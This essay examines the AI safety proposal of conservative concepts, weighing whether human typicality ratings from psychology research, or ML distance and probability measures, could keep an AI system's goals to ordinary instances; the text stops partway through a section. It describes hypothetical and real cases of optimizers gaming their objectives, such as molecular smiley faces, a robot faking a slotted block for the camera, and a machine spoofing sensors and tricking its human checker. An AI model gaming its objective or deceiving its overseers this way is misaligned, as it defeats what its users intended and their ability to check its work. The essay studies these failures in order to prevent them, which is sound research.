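# Human typicality as a safety target for conservative AI concepts

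## The proposal to keep AI systems to typical instances

In AI safety research, conservatism is the proposal that an AI system should keep to typical instances of the concepts in its goals. A system that has learned what a burrito is from a few examples should make burritos much like those, in much the usual way, and avoid strange objects that it would also classify as burritos. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included it among eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), where they asked how a classifier could learn concepts that "exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases".

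Yudkowsky had in mind a "Task AGI", a very capable general system that carries out limited jobs for a user. Nobody knows how to write down everything such a user cares about. Typicality is an attractive target because a system that stuck to ordinary instances might avoid causing harm without a full list of human values. Most burritos, for example, are fine to eat, and most screwdrivers are fine to own.

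### How learning from examples leads to edge cases

A classifier is a program that decides whether something belongs to a category. To build one, engineers collect examples, label each as in or out, and run a training procedure that finds a rule to reproduce the labels. Many rules can do this, and training generally favours a simple one, since simple rules tend to keep working on new cases from the same source.

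A system can also learn the wrong rules. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a US army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, matching the correct label on every training picture. But it was sorting the pictures by brightness, which worked because the photographers had taken every picture of a Soviet tank on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one.

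A classifier like that gives wrong answers when the weather changes. The problem gets worse when engineers use a learned concept as a goal, and a second process searches possible objects or actions for the one that scores highest. The intensity of this search is called optimization pressure. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the score depends on only some of the variables, the search "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result is an edge case, which satisfies the learned concept but differs sharply from the examples in ways the concept ignores.

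In the standard example, Bill Hibbard suggested training an AI on pictures of smiling people and giving it the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why the faces would be tiny. A system that has a quantity of matter M and uses m on each face can make M/m faces. Halving m doubles the score, so the best solution is to make each face the smallest thing that the classifier still accepts as a smile. A system that picked at random among the things its classifier accepts would produce something odd only now and then, while a system that maximizes will do so routinely.

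Testing may give no warning. In a Stanford talk recorded in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), Yudkowsky told the smile story in stages. The early system can produce smiles only by making people happy, and everyone is pleased with it. After an upgrade, it finds that heroin works better. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, and the next version looks for ways to make brains produce their own opiates. Each patch removes one extreme solution, and the search then finds another. Under conservatism, the designers permit only a small region around known good options, rather than forbidding bad ones one at a time.

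### Four rules for seven numbers

In Yudkowsky's introductory example, someone has a category of numbers in mind, and a learner asks about seven numbers. The category includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | Numbers covered | New numbers it admits | Yudkowsky's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit | 21, −1, 9⁹⁹⁹ and so on | Simple |
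| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None | Conservative but not simple |

The three excluded numbers are all even, so the data doesn't rule out an odd number such as 9⁹⁹⁹. A learner that prefers simple rules will accept it. If a search then looks for the largest member of the category, it will never end under "all odd numbers", but under the next two rules it will stop at 19, which the user has already approved.

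One commenter on Arbital doubted that the list is really more complicated than the rule about primes, since four numbers are quick to write down and "prime" needs a definition. This objection is reasonable for four examples. But the list grows with every new example while the rule stays the same length, so with thousands of examples the list is clearly more complicated.

Psychologists have studied the same kind of inference in people with a task called the number game. In the model that *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) adopts, each candidate rule starts with a prior probability and gains or loses support according to how well it explains the examples. Under the model's "size principle", narrower rules that fit the examples gain more support. If examples come at random from a category with s members, each one has probability 1/s, and n of them have probability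 (1/s)ⁿ. If only the numbers from 1 to 100 are considered, "all odd numbers" has 50 members and gives the four accepted numbers a probability of 1 in 6,250,000. The odd numbers from 3 to 19 give 1 in 6,561, and the primes in that range give 1 in 2,401. The examples therefore support the rule about primes about 2,600 times as much as "all odd numbers". A rule that includes only the four accepted numbers gives an even higher probability, 1 in 256, and only a low prior can offset that advantage.

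So a preference for narrow concepts is not unique to AI safety. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested the principle on varied data and found broad support for it. However, people are less cautious than the standard model. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a neural network that first learned to copy that model and then trained further on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers. That further training greatly increased the weight on "evens" and "odds", the broad, simple rules that a conservative learner is supposed to resist.

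The size principle also fits Yudkowsky's example poorly, because it assumes that the examples come from the category, whereas here the learner chose which numbers to ask about. Every rule that fits the answers predicts them equally well, so the evidence does not favour the narrow rules. Preferring them anyway is a decision about which mistakes to risk, and other researchers have decided differently. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed for AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), works on how a system could extend a concept sensibly to unfamiliar cases, as physicists extended "mass" when they adopted special relativity.

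### Neither the simplest boundary nor the smallest

The burrito problem is to have a Task AGI make an actual burrito that is safe to eat. If the designers show it five burritos and five other things, the simplest rule that separates them won't mention poison, because it can classify all ten examples correctly without doing so. The designers can add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it a negative example, but the system may then learn to avoid botulinum and still accept ricin. If they add an example with ricin, the system may still accept radioactive iodine. To make the simplest rule safe, the designers have to think of every way a burrito can kill someone.

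Conservatism shifts much of that work to the good examples. None of the five burritos contained poison, so a boundary that stays close to them will exclude ricin even if nobody thought of ricin. This is the best feature of the proposal, but it depends on the system having some representation of what burritos are made of, because a boundary cannot be narrow along a dimension that the system does not represent.

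In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky asked for a concept that covers "as little area as possible" while still including a new burrito that is not molecularly identical to the old ones. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the same requirement with screwdrivers. A system sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its designers want it to make "a pretty average screwdriver". If it uses the simplest concept, it might make an extremely tiny screwdriver, since tiny ones are cheaper and easier to produce. The smallest concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, so the system can make nothing, because it cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan.

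Taylor and colleagues also considered a middle course, which is to ask for objects that nobody could tell apart from the examples. They discussed doing this with a generative adversarial network, where one program makes objects and another tries to spot the fakes, but doubted that it would work for complex tasks, because spotting a difference is often easier than removing it. If the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the original handles, its screwdrivers will be spotted as fakes. A sensible boundary would allow differences in paint but not in size. Yudkowsky's definition relies on simplicity to separate the differences that matter from those that do not, but it doesn't guarantee that the simplest narrow rule will separate them as a person would.

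### Causes and plans

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one of them is poisonous, so Yudkowsky wanted the system to draw its boundary around the causes of what it senses (here, the burritos as represented in its world model) rather than around the images. A comment under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose group trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block where it looked slotted in the camera images, though it was far away. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem.

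Taylor and colleagues did not expect better sensors to be enough for a highly capable system. Their example is a machine that should put a sandwich in a room. It could show the camera a printed picture of a sandwich, set a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person who presses the button for success. They sketched a way to tell this from lunch. Start from a situation G that certainly contains a sandwich, compress each situation S into a short description φ(S), and score S by how near its description lies to that of G:

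U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

If the designers choose a φ that helps predict later observations, the fake should score badly, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. A machine that fed itself false data from then on could still defeat the test. Taylor and colleagues suggested taking the past into account as well, but left the problem open.

Conservatism applies to means as well as ends. The steps of a conservative plan resemble the ways people have usually reached the goal, or plans the user has already approved. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them rather than building nanomachines to assemble one. In Yudkowsky's other example, a system watches human players run around in a video game and must then move a box across a room. The system can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground. The two kinds of conservatism guard against different failures,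 since an ordinary burrito could be made by nanomachines that keep copying themselves afterwards. If no ordinary plan will work, the system could ask the user whether to take the unusual step.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, later designed an agent in a similar spirit that is reluctant to cause anything unprecedented. A single number sets how pessimistic the agent is, and a more pessimistic agent must observe more before it starts to act.

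In the smile example, a conservative concept might accept only smiles on real human heads whose owners feel pleasure, and a conservative planner might produce them only by familiar means. Yudkowsky's list of familiar means includes "existing drugs like heroin". Heroin was the first thing to go wrong in the Stanford talk, but on Arbital it marks an improvement, which it is compared with a universe of molecular smiley faces.

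### Is it only a classifier that avoids false positives?

A false positive is a thing that the classifier accepts and should have rejected. Readers of the Arbital entry soon asked whether a conservative concept was anything more than a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid them. Engineers already know how to build those. One reader wrote out a formula for the total penalty that training should minimize:

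100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

A wrongly accepted item costs a hundred times as much as a wrongly rejected one, and λ sets how much simplicity counts.

Yudkowsky replied that avoiding false positives is "what every classifier is in some sense intended to do", and that the hard part is specifying how. The training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. In that case the system lacks the information to work out what the designers meant, and the best it can do is stay very close to the examples they approved.

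The seven numbers support Yudkowsky's point. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on them, so both error rates are zero, and multiplying the false-positive rate by a hundred or even a million still gives zero. Only the complexity term remains, so the formula selects the simplest rule. The formula would help if the designers could measure false positives among the things that the system will meet or invent later, but they have no labels for those.

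Another reader pointed to adversarial training, in which engineers look for inputs that fool a classifier and add them to the training data with the right labels. Taylor and colleagues cautioned that people may not be able to judge very weird objects correctly, and that the neural networks of the time still had adversarial examples after such training.

A system that maximizes a classifier's output can go wrong even when the classifier is good. In the discussion under the list of open subproblems, Yudkowsky imagined that the accepted burritos were fresh and the rejected ones stale. The object the classifier accepts most confidently may then have no trace of staleness, or may lie even further along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale, beyond any burrito anyone has seen. Christiano (2016), who favoured solving such problems by learning, thought the learning algorithm could handle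 this kind of mistake if its designers had a good enough judge of burritos.

*Open-Category Classification*, a later post that starts from the burrito passage, suggests one possible extra ingredient, a separate penalty on the share of all possible inputs that the known categories take up. An ordinary two-way classifier divides the whole space of inputs into two enormous regions. With the added penalty, a region with no examples in it defaults to "unknown". That share is hard to measure in practice, because nobody can run through every possible image to find out how large the region for "cat" is.

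Taylor (2016), in *Conservative classifiers*, worked out another answer mathematically. The system either trusts its classifier on an input x or stops and, for instance, asks a person. Taylor assumes only that trusting the classifier costs at most 1 on average over the training data. In the worst case all of that cost sits on a single input, where it can be as high as 1/p_train(x), with p_train(x) the probability of x in training. If p_test(x) is the probability that x comes up now, then keeping the expected cost below a limit d means trusting the classifier on x with probability no higher than

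min{1, d × p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

With d set to 1, an input that is a thousand times more likely now than it was in training gets the classifier's verdict only one time in a thousand. Tiny smiley faces would probably be treated this way, since they hardly occur in ordinary data and a strong search would make them common. Taylor also noted that if every input carries a date, all new inputs are later than all training inputs, so the system will reject nearly everything.

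Both designs add a penalty for going where there are no examples, which the reader's formula lacks. But like the paint on the screwdriver, the date on an input makes it differ from the training data in a way that nobody minds, and neither design has a way to separate such differences from the ones that matter by itself.

### What the authors claimed, and a stronger argument

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky calls conservatism "one component among others", not a solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values. He grants that a genie that fulfils wishes in normal ways is closer to safe but still hardly safe. He is more hopeful in the Stanford talk, where he says conservatism might become the core of an approach in which designers extend a system's abilities by approving new things a few at a time. Taylor and colleagues were more doubtful. They could not yet say what counts as a reasonable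 conservative concept, or whether such concepts are "a natural kind", a real grouping with something in common beyond our intuitions about it. One of their suggestions was to count as conservative whatever is unambiguously positive. In the number example, those would be the numbers that every candidate rule accepts. This leaves the difficulty of choosing the candidates, since only the original four numbers qualify if the bare list is a candidate, while all seven primes qualify if it is not.

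The strongest argument that typicality is a sufficient criterion for safety requires four premises.

1. The system can identify what people would call typical.
2. Typical instances are acceptable, in the sense that the people affected or responsible would approve of them if they understood them and their consequences.
3. A search confined to typical instances will not find a dangerous one.
4. What is lost by excluding the atypical is worth the safety gained.

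If all four premises hold, designers can confine a system to typical instances, reached by typical means, and let it work. The second and third premises are distinct. The second is best read as a claim that typical instances are generally acceptable, which can be true even if a few are bad. The third is that a strong search will not pick out those few.

The proposal makes weaker claims than this at every step. A conservative boundary surrounds the training examples, which may or may not match what people find typical, and Arbital's list of open subproblems has "typicality" as a separate item, related to conservatism. The heroin example shows that Yudkowsky did not consider means acceptable just because they were familiar. On the third premise, the Arbital entry warns that a conservative concept could contain dangerous instances that a strong search could find. On the fourth, Yudkowsky wrote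 that the aim was not to cripple the system's abilities, which leaves open how much ability a conservative system would give up.

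## What people mean when they call something typical

The case for typicality assumes that a system can identify what people would call typical, and therefore that people mean one thing by the word. Psychologists have studied typicality since the 1970s, mostly by showing people members of a category and asking how good an example each one is. Their experiments distinguish at least four things that these ratings can reflect.

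Frequency is how often something occurs in a base distribution, which is the population of examples or actions being counted. Central tendency is closeness to the average of a category's members, or to the features most of them share. An ideal is the feature value that would best serve the category's purpose, whether or not any member has it, and people sometimes call a thing typical because it is close to the ideal. Normality is what people regard as normal, which mixes the average with the ideal.

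### Cars, elevators and shared features

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked why people consider a car a better example of a vehicle than an elevator. They chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, for which they already had typicality ratings. Cars were rated the most typical of the vehicles and elevators the least, while guns were rated the most typical of the weapons and screwdrivers the least. Four hundred psychology students then listed attributes of these items, with a minute and a half for each.

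An attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, so an attribute of 15 vehicles was worth 15 points. Each item's score was the total for all its attributes:

score(x) = Σ n(a), summed over every attribute a of item x

Here n(a) is the number of items in the category with attribute a. The items' ranking by this score closely matched their ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (identical rankings would give 1). The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. Rosch and Mervis called this pattern "family resemblance", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, because each member shares features with some of the others but the whole category has few or no features in common.

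A correlation between existing ratings and features cannot show what causes what, so Rosch and Mervis also created categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned a string more easily, and rated it a better example, when it had more in common with the other strings in its category.

The score counts kinds of thing, regardless of how many of each kind exist. Even if elevators outnumbered cars a thousand to one, an elevator would still share few attributes with trucks, buses and bicycles, so its score would not change. The experiment is therefore evidence about central tendency but not about frequency.

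Rosch and Mervis also tried to keep approval out of typicality ratings. They asked people rating pictures to think of a "doggy dog", such as a retriever, and told them that the judgment had nothing to do with how much they liked the thing. Someone might prefer to own a Pekinese and still find it a less doggy dog. Later experiments suggest that approval influences typicality judgments anyway.

### Graded ratings and sharp boundaries

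People rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when the category has a definition. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) tested odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. Subjects rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, just as people do with fruit, and in a timed task they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their categories. Rating a car as a better example of a vehicle than an elevator therefore does not show that an elevator is only partly a vehicle.

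Armstrong and colleagues then asked new subjects whether being an odd number is a matter of degree. The subjects said it is not, but still went on to rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. In this kind of research, adults call 400 a better even number than 798, though both are divisible by two.

A low typicality rating does not show that something is near the edge of its category. This suits a conservative system. In Yudkowsky's number example, 9⁹⁹⁹ is as odd as 3, and a system could leave it out as a poor example without being wrong about what "odd" means. But typicality ratings fall gradually, with no clear place to stop, so the designers have to choose a cut-off. The definition of an odd number won't help them, because the numbers they want to exclude are also odd.

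Everyday categories may have blurred boundaries as well as graded typicality ratings. *Natural categories* describes an experiment at Princeton University in which 30 students decided whether items belonged to various categories and 24 others rated how typical the items were. It concludes that no clear line separates members from nonmembers. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, argues that prototype theory, which holds that people compare a thing with a mental summary of its category, can explain both kinds of gradation. But people will grade examples of "odd number", which has a sharp boundary, as well as examples of "burrito", which probably has a blurred one. This is consistent with both papers, but it means that proving a boundary is blurred requires evidence other than typicality ratings.

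### When the best example is an extreme one

For some categories, central tendency doesn't explain which members people consider typical. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people put together to serve a goal, such as clothes to wear in the snow. He had people rate category members for their similarity to one another, their familiarity, how often they occurred as members and how well they served the goal. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that central tendency had the most influence on which members people thought were good examples of ordinary categories, but no influence for goal-based categories, where the best example was the one that served the goal best. A down jacket is an excellent example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is extremely warm, even if it has little in common with a pair of gloves.

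For the category "foods to eat on a diet," the ideal is zero calories. *Ad Hoc Categories*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that an ideal matters because it serves the goal, which it can do even when few or no members of the category have it.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep an AI system away from extremes by having it aim at human typicality. A system that looked for what people judge to be the most typical diet food would push the calories towards zero, and a person who ate nothing else would starve. Unlike the classifier behind the molecular smiley faces, this system could go to an extreme even if it had learned the human judgment perfectly, because people judge diet foods with fewer calories to be more typical.

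Barsalou's subjects rated things they knew about, so the experiments show the direction of their preferences among familiar things but not how far those preferences extend beyond them. Someone who considers celery a better example of diet food than bread might well object to a bowl of flavoured cellulose. A system that can invent new things could keep going in the preferred direction long after the raters would have stopped.

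Goal-based categories are also common. Personality traits work similarly. Someone who gives away all their income is a better example of a generous person than someone who gives 1%. Much of what people might ask of an AI system also has a goal built into it, such as finding ways to cut a company's costs. Plans are the clearest case, since any plan belongs to the category of ways to reach its goal. A designer who asked people how good an example each plan was might end up collecting their opinions of how well it would work. Yudkowsky's conservative plans avoid this problem because they follow precedent.

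### Tree experts and students

Nobody made trees for a purpose, so one might expect ideals to matter little in judging them. Lynch and colleagues used Rosch and Mervis's instructions to ask 24 tree professionals around Chicago and 20 students at Northwestern University to rate 48 local species. For each species, they also had a typical height from field guides, a count of trees along the streets of two suburbs, ratings of familiarity, and measures of its similarity to the others. They measured "weediness" by how often professionals in an earlier sorting task had put a species in a group of weed trees, which tend to have weak wood, drop branches, clog gutters and come up where nobody wants them.

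The table shows each factor's correlation with the typicality ratings, holding other factors constant. Values smaller than 0.3 are too weak to be reliable.

| Raters | Height | Weediness | Being able to identify the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.88 |
| 10 parks maintenance workers | 0.26 | −0.55 | 0.12 |
| 9 landscapers | 0.57 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 taxonomists | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

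For the professionals as a whole, similarity to other trees somewhat influenced judgments of typicality, but less than height or weediness did. Their best examples were unusually tall trees that were not weedy. Weediness clearly depends on what people want from a tree, but Lynch and colleagues could not find a goal that height served. They suggested that height might matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs.

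The students judged typicality almost entirely by familiarity, and sometimes by the familiarity of a name. Few of them had heard of the Amur maple, but they ranked it first, presumably because they knew other maples. The professionals ranked this tree, which grows to only about 17 feet, 46th out of 48. The honey locust was the third most common species in the street counts, but the students ranked it 37th. They must have walked past many honey locusts without knowing what they were. With the other factors held constant, a species' frequency made no reliable difference to either group's judgments.

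Professionals' and students' ratings of the trees correlated at only 0.38. The three kinds of professional agreed much better with one another, at 0.75 to 0.81, but they still differed in what they looked for. A tree's height affected the ratings of landscapers and taxonomists but had no reliable effect on those of maintenance workers.

Lynch and colleagues also report a comparison by the anthropologist Scott Atran, who used 104 pictures of Central American birds. Students at the University of Michigan and the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala both treated small perching birds as most similar to other birds. The students called these the truest birds, but the Itzaj chose birds such as the wild turkey, explaining that it was beautiful and had tasty meat.

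A city's planting system that learned typicality from the students might line the streets with Amur maples, while one that learned from the professionals would choose white oaks. Neither choice is dangerous, but in technical fields most people know about as much as the students knew about trees, and their ratings may reflect little more than which names they recognize. Experts have better information, but they also have the preferences of their trade.

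### Between the average and the ideal

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked what people mean by "normal". They recruited 92 people online and asked them about 20 topics, such as how much television a person watches in a day. Each participant estimated either the average, the ideal or the normal amounts. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount, so by these answers the average person watches more television than is normal.

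The normal figure fell between the average and the ideal on 14 of the 20 topics, but how close it came to the ideal varied a great deal. Participants guessed that people tell 24 lies a week on average, thought about 3 would be ideal and called 8 normal. For the share of middle school students who are bullied, however, the normal figure was 27%, close to the average of 28% and far from the ideal of 2%. They thought it normal for a doctor to be 18.5 minutes late, slightly worse than their guess at the average. Bear and Knobe had picked topics on which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the 14 out of 20 result applies to topics of that kind.

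"Normal" might simply be an odd word, so they ran another study with 542 people and the usual questions about typicality. It used short descriptions of dogs, salads, grandmothers and five other categories, six descriptions for each. Some participants rated how average each one was, some how ideal, and others how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. Averageness alone accounted for 50% of the variation in typicality. Averageness and idealness together accounted for 87%, according to the formula

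typicality = constant + 0.52 × averageness + 0.39 × idealness

The most average grandmother in the set loved her grandchildren but sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be alone. Participants judged a sweeter grandmother, who told stories and knitted in front of her grandchildren, to be less average but more typical. Typicality depended on both averageness and idealness, and their weights varied by category. For dogs, averageness had more than twice the weight of idealness, but for salads, the closest category to burritos in the study, idealness had more weight.

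In the formula, a high score for either averageness or idealness can make up for a low score for the other. An item with 6 out of 7 for averageness and 3 for idealness gets the same typicality as one with 3 for averageness and 7 for idealness, since both add 4.29 to the constant. A search for high typicality could therefore move away from ordinary examples if it found others that were close enough to ideal. Nobody knows whether the formula would hold for things much stranger than these salads and grandmothers.

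The television and grandmother results are correlations across topics and descriptions that people already had opinions about. In a further experiment, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each. Each picture came with a grade from A to F for how well that stagnar worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the researchers set the best length at random for each person. Participants then asked to adjust a picture until it showed a normal stagnar moved it towards both the average and the best length. Those asked for an average stagnar did not move it towards the best length, and if anything moved it slightly away. So people could tell what was average, but they meant something else by "normal".

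Bear and Knobe did not ask which amount of television is most common. If ten people watched 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours a day, the most common amount would be 1 hour, but the average would be 4 hours, the same as the participants' guess.

| Sense of "typical" | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Which amount is most common on the street? | 1 hour |
| Central tendency | What is the average? | 4 hours |
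| Closeness to an ideal | What amount would be best? | 2.34 hours |
| Normality | What amount is normal? | 3.03 hours |

A household assistant told to allow a child a typical amount of television could justify anything from one hour to four. If the three people who watch an hour a day moved away, the most common amount would rise to four hours and the average to about 5.3, while the ideal would not change. The amount people called normal would probably rise too, but by less than the average.

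### Which sense the safety proposal needs

Frequency alone cannot define what is typical, because counting how common a thing is depends on first judging what it resembles. In the detailed scans that Taylor and colleagues imagined, each screwdriver occurs exactly once, so none is more frequent than any other until somebody decides which differences to ignore. Frequency still looks like the natural choice for a cautious system, and it is the easiest sense of typicality for a machine to approximate, for instance by the probability that a language model gives to a sentence.

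The proposal needs "typical" to mean close to the central tendency, because it protects against unforeseen poisons by staying close to the features that good burritos share. Closeness to an ideal is the wrong target for a system meant to avoid extremes, as the diet foods show.

For a safety target, typicality has to mean central tendency in the sense of Rosch and Mervis, measured by shared features, and not closeness to an arithmetic average. Cars keep to the left in Britain and to the right in France, and the average of their positions is the middle of the road. A system that compares each option with actual examples would choose one side or the other, though it would still need information about which country it was in. The features also have to include those that matter for safety. The students in Rosch and Mervis's 1975 study listed what came to mind in 90 seconds, and few people describing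 a burrito would mention that it contains no ricin, so a system that took its features from human descriptions could miss the most important one.

Some evidence also suggests that central tendency is the sense of "typical" that supports a conservative designer's reasoning. The designer expects that if ordinary burritos are safe, similar ones will be too. People do draw stronger conclusions about a category from its typical members than from its atypical ones. But Rein, Goldwater and Markman point out in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* that researchers have found this mostly in categories whose most typical members are also the central ones. The finding therefore gives no reason to trust conclusions drawn from a member that is typical because it is ideal.

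Human judgments of what is typical are partly evaluative, which gives them an advantage over central tendency. A system that aimed at a normal week would tell 8 lies instead of the average 24, and someone who learned that a burrito contained poison would no doubt call it a very bad example of a burrito. If the evaluative part worked reliably, typicality would already include some of the approval that the argument's second premise requires. Legal judgments of what is reasonable similarly mix the average and the ideal.

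But it doesn't work reliably. The ideal had almost no effect on what people called a normal amount of bullying, where one would want a large effect. The ideal also changes with people and their purposes, from the maintenance worker's tree to the Itzaj hunter's bird. Psychologists disagree about how stable typicality is. Some hold that it reflects features everyone can learn from the world, and others that it shifts with context. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues used people's ratings of similarity and features to estimate how many variants of a common concept exist in a population, because many social and legal conflicts come down to disagreements about meaning. A boundary that depends on approval would inherit those disagreements, and its designers might not notice, because a single typicality score doesn't separate how ordinary something is from how much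 people admire it.

It is better to collect the two judgments separately, by asking people how ordinary an option is and then whether they approve of it. The hunting tool experiment gives some hope that this is possible, since people who had to show an average stagnar were not drawn towards the best one. But the wording of the question matters. When the tree professionals were asked for good examples, they marked down the weeds even though the instructions told them to set liking aside. Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, observe that scientists routinely compare things with the average, and treat this as a habit that needs explaining. A designer who wants central tendency from people will have to ask for it explicitly, because asking for what is "typical", "normal" or "a good example" can lead them to include what they think is good.

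## Whether AI systems measure the same typicality as people

People can't rate most of the plans and objects that an AI system generates, so the system needs a measure of typicality that it can compute. Engineers mostly use either distance or probability as a stand-in for human ratings.

A neural network represents each word or picture as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that work like coordinates, so things the network treats as similar lie close together. To score how typical a robin is as a bird, an engineer can average the embeddings of many birds and measure how far the robin's embedding is from that average, or more simply measure how close the embedding of "robin" is to that of "bird". Generative models, which learn to produce text or pictures like their training data, can also estimate how probable any output is. A filter could then reject outputs below a chosen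 probability.

Distance is meant to measure central tendency, and probability is meant to measure frequency. The item at the very centre or with the highest probability scores best, but it can be very unusual.

### Why the middle is almost empty

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, but anyone who saw it would be astonished. Each sequence with 60 heads is less probable, but there are vastly more of them.

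A bell curve in many dimensions behaves the same way. Let x be a list of d numbers, each varying independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density at x is proportional to

exp(−‖x‖² / 2)

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the mean. The density is highest at the mean itself. But each of the d numbers adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so a sample usually lies about √d from the mean. With 10,000 numbers, nearly every sample is between 98 and 102 away. The chance of landing in a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and the region around the mean is too small for its high density to matter.

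*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives an example with images. If the mean were a plain grey image, that image would have the highest density, but samples would almost never look like it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that an outlier detector could reasonably flag the mean.

Human bodies show something similar. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, using ten measurements that matter for clothing. Daniels counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that covers the middle 25 to 30% of the group. If the measurements were independent and each range held 30% of the men, 0.3¹⁰ of them, or about 6 in a million, would be average on all ten.

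Body measurements aren't independent, because tall men tend to have long arms. The table compares the number of men left after each step with the number we would expect if the measurements were independent, given how many men fell within each range.

| Measurement added | Men still average | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
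| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

So at most of the steps, more men remained than would have if the measurements had been unrelated, but nobody passed all ten. Daniels also checked 100 other measurements of one of the two men who had passed nine steps, and only 62 of those measurements fell within the middle 40% of the group.

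The airmen show that an item can be central and still be very rare. They do not refute central tendency as a measure of typicality, since most people would probably still call a man with ten average measurements typical. But the rarity matters because the case for conservatism relies on experience. People trust ordinary burritos because they have eaten many like them, and nobody has that kind of experience with an item that is average in every respect. Daniels advised engineers to design for a range of sizes instead of the average one. A conservative system should likewise accept anything within the range of the good examples rather than aim for the centre.

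An unusually average body is harmless, but the most probable outputs of a generative model can be plainly wrong. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the pictures that image generators rate as most likely. Depending on the search settings, these were blurry pictures or unnatural cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) studied why models trained on complex pictures give higher likelihoods to simpler pictures from other sources but never generate them. The explanation is similar to the one for the bell curve, since the simple pictures take up so little space that their total probability is almost zero despite their high density.

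A filter that accepted everything above some level of probability would therefore accept the blurs. The 2019 paper proposed accepting only outputs in the "typical set", the region where nearly all of a model's samples fall (a technical term unrelated to people's typicality ratings). For most generative models, however, nobody can work out exactly where that region is, and the test's success varied a great deal from model to model. Kamkari and colleagues had better results, though still only a partial solution, when they combined the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions a picture can vary in locally.

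Probability is a better measure of typicality for short outputs than for long ones. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compares people's word associations with those of language models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The models' associations were generally more typical of people's at lower temperatures. A word association is a single choice, and the most probable word is often the one people would give. But a long plan involves thousands of choices, and always taking the most probable one may produce a plan that is atypical overall, like getting 100 heads in 100 coin tosses.

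### Tests of distance and probability

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues tested distance on more than 40 language models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s and grouped the items by their embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with people's categories, the models reached about 0.55 at their best stage of processing.

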